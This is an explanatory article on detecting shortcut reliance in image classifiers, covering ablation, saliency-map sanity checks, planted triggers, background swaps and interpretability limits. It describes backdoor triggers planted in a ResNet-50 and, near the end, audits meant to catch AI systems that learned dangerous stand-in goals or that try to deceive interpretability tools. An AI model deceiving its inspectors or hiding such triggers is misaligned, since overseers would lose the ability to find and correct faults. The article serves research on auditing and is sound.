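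The edit's success on other classes is good evidence that the layer's response to snowy ground caused many of the mistakes. The edit had only small side effects. Accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three pictures. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that the edit would be wrong for a class that needs snow, and that a person still has to choose what to edit.

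For wolves and huskies, the choice of target would matter a lot. Turning snow into grass in model A would have the same effect as zero ablation, because every background would then count as evidence for "husky".

### An attention head fixed on corner text

Results are hardest to interpret when a component clearly responds to a suspicious cue but removing the component has little effect. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet as it processed 200 chest X-rays. The tenth head in layer 8 often concentrated on the top left corner, where hospital software stamps text. On one X-ray, it put 34.6% of its attention on one of the 196 patches.

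The researchers called an X-ray affected if the head's average attention in that corner was more than twice its average attention in the centre, which was true of 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%). They then filled in the corner with realistic surrounding texture. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on affected X-rays and hardly changed on the others. This is evidence that something in the corner, probably the text, draws the head's attention.

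To test whether the head mattered for diagnosis, they ablated it in a separate transformer that other developers had fine-tuned on X-rays. The predicted label changed for 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the rest, which was not a significant difference ($p = 0.340$). When they also removed two more heads with concentrated attention, labels changed for 9.8% of the affected X-rays and 11.7% of the rest ($p = 0.532$).

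Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network carries the text signal in many components, so removing three leaves enough copies to produce the same answer. Such redundancy is possible, which is a good reason not to treat a failed ablation as proof of safety. But a classifier that doesn't use the text at all would give the same result. The researchers say the second ablation rules out a weak signal, because they had already shown that text affects the head. That evidence is about the head's attention and doesn't show whether the diagnosis depends on it.

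The rival explanation is also plausible because the head already attended to corners in a network trained on everyday photographs, which wouldn't have taught it to connect hospital text with disease. The head may just respond to isolated spots of high contrast. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that the behaviour survived fine-tuning on X-rays, but that doesn't show that it contributes to the answer. The non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect either, because with 123 and 77 X-rays, the difference in changed labels after removing one head has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

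The deciding experiment is to remove the text from the X-ray and record the fine-tuned classifier's diagnosis scores. No component can then carry the text, however many copies the network would otherwise make. The researchers had already made suitable pictures but used them only to measure attention.

| Intervention | If the classifier uses text through many components | If the classifier doesn't use the text |
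|---|---|---|
| Ablate three heads | little difference between affected and other X-rays | little difference |
| Fill in the text | diagnosis scores change | no more change than from filling in an empty corner |
| Paste in text that accompanied another diagnosis in training | scores move towards that diagnosis | no more change than from pasting in neutral text |

The ablated classifier was trained on CheXpert, but the 200 test X-rays come from a COVID-19 collection, so the classifier may not have learned to associate their stamps with any diagnosis. For a fair test, researchers would first count which stamps accompany which diagnoses in CheXpert, then swap those stamps between patients, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on two X-rays. If the scores changed, the researchers could patch activations from the X-ray without text into the run with text, adding more heads until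 the effect disappeared, to measure how widely the signal is spread across the network.

### Why repairing one shortcut can expose another

When a test confirms that a classifier relies on a shortcut, removing the shortcut can make the classifier worse on some pictures. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, credits Li and colleagues with documenting this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). He explains it with a model in which the animal and each shortcut add or subtract a fixed number of points.

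Suppose the wolf photographs usually have both snow and a photographer's tag. A wolf's face adds 2 points to the wolf score's lead over the husky score. Snow adds 3 points, and grass subtracts 3. A tag adds 1.5, and its absence subtracts 1.5. The classifier labels a wolf correctly if the total is positive.

| Wolf photograph | Uses snow and tag | Tag reliance removed | Snow reliance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
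| Snow, tag | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Snow, no tag | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Grass, tag | 0.5 | −1 (wrong) | 3.5 |
| Grass, no tag | −2.5 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 |

Once the tag no longer counts, the classifier gets tagged wolves on grass wrong, because the tag had helped the face outweigh the misleading background. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. The weight on snow is still 3, but a researcher who tested only tagged photographs would see a new gap between snow and grass and might conclude that reliance on snow had increased. In Alavi's model, extending a repair to another shortcut never makes the worst group worse, and here that group's score improves from −2.5 to −1. Removing the reliance on snow first would have been enough to get every wolf right, because the face outweighs the tag.

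In simulations of this model, the direction of the change in accuracy matched the theory in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. But when the repair edited only half of the training examples, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. The model also assumes that the shortcuts vary independently within each class.

Reliance on the remaining shortcut can increase too, especially if the cues almost always occur together. Gradient descent may then divide the weight between snow and the tag. Retraining without the tags leaves more error to correct, and a larger weight on snow is an easy way to reduce it. *MiMu* (2025), a study of methods against several shortcuts at once, describes the interaction between such cues as unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the classifier may switch to a shortcut nobody has identified.

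A repaired classifier needs new tests for the other suspected cues, both individually and in combination. Two cues, each present or absent, give four kinds of wolf photograph to test, but ten cues give 1,024, and some of those combinations may not exist in any collection.

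## Does inspection show that the intended concept was learned?

Suppose someone inspects a wolf–husky classifier and lists the features behind its score. The list contains muzzles, ears and eye colour, but no snow. To conclude that the classifier has learned to tell the animals apart, the inspector needs four premises:

1. The description is true of the network.
2. It covers everything that matters to the output.
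3. A person can recognise each feature and judge whether it belongs to the intended concept.
4. What holds on the inspected pictures also holds in use.

If all four premises hold, every feature that affects the score belongs to the intended concept. Even then, the classifier may have learned only part of the concept. A classifier that relies only on eye colour uses no shortcut, but it will misclassify brown-eyed huskies. Ordinary test pictures expose that failure well, since many huskies have brown eyes, but the four premises are harder to check.

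### Is the description true of the network?

An explanation can look right even if it barely depends on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are heatmaps meant to show which pixels matter to a classifier's answer. They replaced the trained weights of an Inception v3 network with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and made new maps at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change a great deal.

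Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. Results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone who looked only at which areas were bright would have noticed little change. But the signs in the map, which mark pixels as evidence for or against the class, lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random.

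In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

The maps that failed these tests closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no neural network. On a photograph of a husky in snow, an edge detector would mark the eyes, ears and muzzle and leave the smooth snow dark. A map like this would reassure an inspector even if the classifier relied on the snow.

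Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the weights. Circuits meet this minimal requirement more easily, because researchers build them from the network's own components and check them by ablation, but they can still mislead. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, jacob_drori repeated a 2025 study of language models in which most weights are zero, a design meant to give small, readable circuits. The replication reproduced the main results but also found evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute, so a circuit's readability is poor evidence that it is accurate.

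### Does it cover everything that matters?

Most published explanations leave a lot out. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant objects that current work fails to explain much of models' performance. A commenter on a later post estimated that researchers had explained 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they had tried to explain. These are informal judgements about language models, but the circuits described earlier also account for only part of the behaviour, and the rest of the network produces the remainder.

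A high share isn't necessarily enough either. Suppose the wolf score's lead over the husky score has a variance of 25 across the inspected photographs, and snow adds 4 points to it in 8% of them, independently of everything else. Snow then accounts for a variance of $4^2 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 1.2$, which is less than 5% of the total. A description that reproduces 95% of the variance could therefore omit snow, even though 4 points would be enough to make the classifier label many huskies as wolves.

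A description can also match the network almost perfectly on familiar data but fail on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on strings of 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. An attention head does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position. The researchers simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most, a common first step in interpreting a model.

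With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was almost always right but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have expected errors that the original didn't make.

Another simplification caused the opposite error. The researchers made the head attend only to its single best match. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. Someone inspecting the simplified model would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on these strings.

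Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger when the task required using one feature precisely than when several local cues contributed. Image classifiers often add up local evidence, so their gaps may be smaller, but the experiments didn't test any.

### Can a person recognise the shortcut?

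In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in classifiers and tested whether explanations revealed them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. In each contaminated training set, the pictures of one class had a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a model relied on the signal, the researchers added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if it then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the signal's class. Models that stayed below 10% for every signal and class served as normal models for comparison.

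The researchers then compared heatmaps using a score of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays and the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, X-ray with a tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
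| Normal model, X-ray with a tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models against each other, X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, and only somewhat less when it doesn't. Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores in both rows. This fits the earlier finding that it behaves like an edge detector, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses them.

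The bottom row shows the case where the inspector has no X-rays with the tag. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty model's maps look much like the normal model's. The other methods' maps differ more, but a difference doesn't show what is wrong, and two normal models from separate training runs might differ as much. No faithful map could mark the tag on these X-rays, because they don't contain it. For the blurred background, none of the heatmap methods gave a reliable warning, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

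In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model themselves. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV, one of the three kinds of explanation, measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user has to name in advance.

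| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led people without a warning to reject the faulty model. But heatmaps and TCAV did help these people slightly, lowering their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal model's at 4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the typical participant had doubts but would not have stopped the model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model.

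Most participants in the original husky–wolf experiment did name the snow, but that cue was easy to spot. The 2022 study also didn't test circuits or sparse autoencoders, which can reveal a feature that nobody has named in advance, although a person would still have to recognise it.

Some cues are invisible. For example, wildlife photographers might take most of the wolf pictures with long lenses, while owners photograph their huskies with phones. Stojnić and colleagues found similar patterns in about 40 million captioned pictures from the web, with longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land, and different exposure times for birds and kitchens.

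In their experiments with ImageNet's compression settings, the researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could read the setting from each of a ResNet-50's five blocks. The setting became harder to read in the deeper blocks of a network trained on the original pictures, but easier to read towards the output of one trained with a strong link between setting and class. The second network also encoded resizing and camera make better than the first, although the researchers had linked neither to the classes.

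The photographs that most activate a compression detector may have nothing visible in common, so an inspector would probably mark it as unclear. Worse, the inspector might mistake a shortcut for the intended concept. Other researchers have found that networks, including ones trained on ImageNet, use frequency shortcuts, which depend on how rapidly brightness varies across a picture. For example, a zebra's stripes produce a distinctive pattern of frequencies. If a detector of that pattern responds most strongly to zebras, a person will see only zebras among its top pictures and name it "zebra", though striped cloth might activate it too.

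### Does it still hold on other pictures?

A detector that is inactive on every inspected picture adds nothing to any score, so ablating it or patching its activation between those pictures has no effect. Someone who inspects the wolf–husky classifier using only summer photographs may therefore miss its snow detector.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created this kind of hidden behaviour by training a ResNet-50 to respond to 12 triggers that had nothing to do with the right answer. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made it answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a real fork in the photograph made it answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time. They planted the emoji trigger by altering only one training picture in 3,000. Accuracy on ordinary validation pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, but nobody could have identified the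 emoji as the problem from that drop.

A method that only examines a given set of pictures cannot find a trigger that appears in none of them. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap methods on the easier task of marking a trigger patch already in the picture, and most struggled to do better than an edge detector. Methods that construct new pictures to make the classifier give a chosen answer, including feature visualization, did better at helping people find the triggers, but still left much room for improvement.

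Reading the weights should help here, because an emoji detector is connected to "bullfrog" whether or not anyone shows the network an emoji. But an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a collection of research on language models, explains that superposition also produces large weights between features that never interact on the data. Chen and colleagues discount such accidental weights, but their discount would also hide the emoji detector's connection. Weights and ordinary photographs therefore can't show whether a connection that has had no effect so far would matter for other images.

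### What it is worth to find nothing

One confirmed shortcut is enough to refute the claim that a classifier goes by the intended concept. If changing only the snow changes the classifier's answer from husky to wolf, the claim is false, even though the network may also have learned the intended features. Confirming a shortcut requires an intervention. The attention head that focused on corner text in chest X-rays suggested a shortcut, but ablating it gave no evidence that the diagnosis depended on the text.

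A search that finds nothing supports the claim only as far as it would have found a shortcut if there had been one. Let $p$ be the chance, before the search, that the classifier relies on a shortcut, and $d$ the chance that the search would find and confirm it. If the search never confirms a shortcut that isn't there, the chance that one remains after an empty search is

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

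| Chance of a shortcut before the search | After an empty search that finds 90% of shortcuts | After an empty search that finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 86% |

The top row might describe a classifier whose makers varied the backgrounds in the training photos, and the bottom row one trained on photos where nearly all the wolves stood in snow. Even after a very good search for a shortcut, the odds that the second classifier learned the intended concept are still close to even.

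Planting shortcuts and counting how many an inspector finds gives an estimate of $d$, and the two studies with planted signals nearly do this. But the estimate may not apply to natural shortcuts. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, which could make them easier to find than a slight preference for one kind of camera. A single search that finds nothing is also less informative than several, since circuits can differ from run to run.

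### Swapping the background

Behavioural tests measure what the classifier does when a cue changes, without needing a description of its features. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and cut the objects out of their backgrounds. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of its own class, and then onto one from a random class. Both versions have cut edges and mismatched lighting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class, not of the editing.

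A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was right 82.3% of the time with backgrounds from the object's own class and 76.3% with random backgrounds, a gap of 6 points. The same architecture trained on only the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points. The researchers found no evidence that the number of images or the fineness of the classes explained the difference between the gaps.

The worst cases were much worse than these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the available backgrounds made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background did this to 52% of non-insect objects. The average gap is useful for someone sorting holiday photographs, but the worst case matters more for someone whose camera will face one unusual background for years.

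Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 percentage points, at some cost on the originals.

Newer networks still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP. They ranked pairs of object and background by how much the two classes' weights differed in the last layers of ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily from the most similar pairs to the most different, by about 9 to 19 percentage points. Distances based on the meanings of the class names gave different curves, so the result concerns classes whose weights differ, which aren't always those whose names differ in meaning. With the object removed and the gap filled in, six representative models still chose the missing object's class from 1,000 classes 13.3% of the time.

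Tests that vary a cue, such as the background, directly measure how much a classifier depends on it, even if nobody understands how the classifier works. But they cover only the cues that somebody thought to vary. If a husky wears a harness, the harness moves with the dog onto every new background, so a classifier that relied on harnesses could still pass.

### Would tests alone be enough?

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. The case is fairly strong for shortcuts, because every suspicion that comes from inspection needs a behavioural test anyway, and people can find suspicions more easily by looking at the classifier's mistakes or counting what appears with each label. Casper and colleagues accept that studying the network's answers by hand may work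 as well as an interpretability tool, or better, if the relevant pictures are already available. Some participants in the husky–wolf experiment noticed the snow before seeing any explanation.

Some cues are easy to overlook in the pictures and cause few visible mistakes, such as the copyright tags on the horse photographs and the padding around the aeroplanes. Hardly anyone would have thought to vary these before seeing them highlighted in heatmaps. Simple edits then confirmed that both were cues.

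Inspection can also help explain a failure that tests have found. For one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues read a class from each patch separately. In some of the wrong answers, many patches still gave the right class, but the final class vector didn't. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the pictures studied. Most of the fall in accuracy came from cases in which few patches gave the right class, and those need a different repair.

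Using both tests and inspection is worthwhile if they miss different shortcuts. Suppose tests miss 30% of shortcuts and inspection misses 60%. Together they miss 18% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if inspection misses everything the tests miss. Both could miss compression traces, since few people would think to test for them and nobody can see them in the pictures that activate a detector most strongly.

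### Auditing models before deployment

Some AI safety researchers hope to use the same argument on much more capable systems, which they fear may have learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal. Evan Hubinger (2019) gave an early account of this hope in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, though he stresses that it is his interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, inspection gives developers a "mulligan", or second try. They check what a system has learned before releasing it, and if they find a dangerous stand-in, they discard the system and train another.

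Retraining a model after finding a shortcut helps less if the training data stay the same. If nine out of ten training runs produce a shortcut and the search finds 90% of those shortcuts, nearly half of the models that pass still have one. Developers who find snow in the wolf circuit should change the training photographs before they retrain the model.

Olah's team, then at OpenAI, measured its progress with an "auditing game". In the team's example, one researcher alters an image classifier, perhaps so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as "rifle". Another researcher has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing any of the classifier's mistakes. Repeating the game many times with different changes would measure the chance that an audit finds a fault.

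Hubinger makes an exception for systems that try to deceive the tools. An image classifier does not do this, so it is the easier case. In the same account, Olah expected features to become clearer as networks improved, up to about human level, and then to become clear but alien to people. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that more accurate ImageNet networks tended to score lower on interpretability, which counts against the first part of this prediction, at least for single neurons and channels.

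The hope has remained influential. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda replied in 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which rejects a view he used to hold. He doubts that inspection can prove that something is absent, since nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Superposition and the errors of current tools make such proof harder still. He has similar doubts about behavioural tests, so he recommends combining imperfect methods, including inspection because its errors differ from those of the tests.

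One commenter suggested getting around the missing percentage by running only the part of the model that people understand and discarding the rest. For a classifier, this would mean replacing the network with the extracted circuit, so nothing outside the circuit could affect the answer. The circuit would have to be accurate enough to use, and its makers would still have to recognise every feature in it. Another commenter objected that the exact activation values in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that the names of its entries leave out. For example, an entry called "muzzle" might be slightly more active when the wolf is standing in snow.
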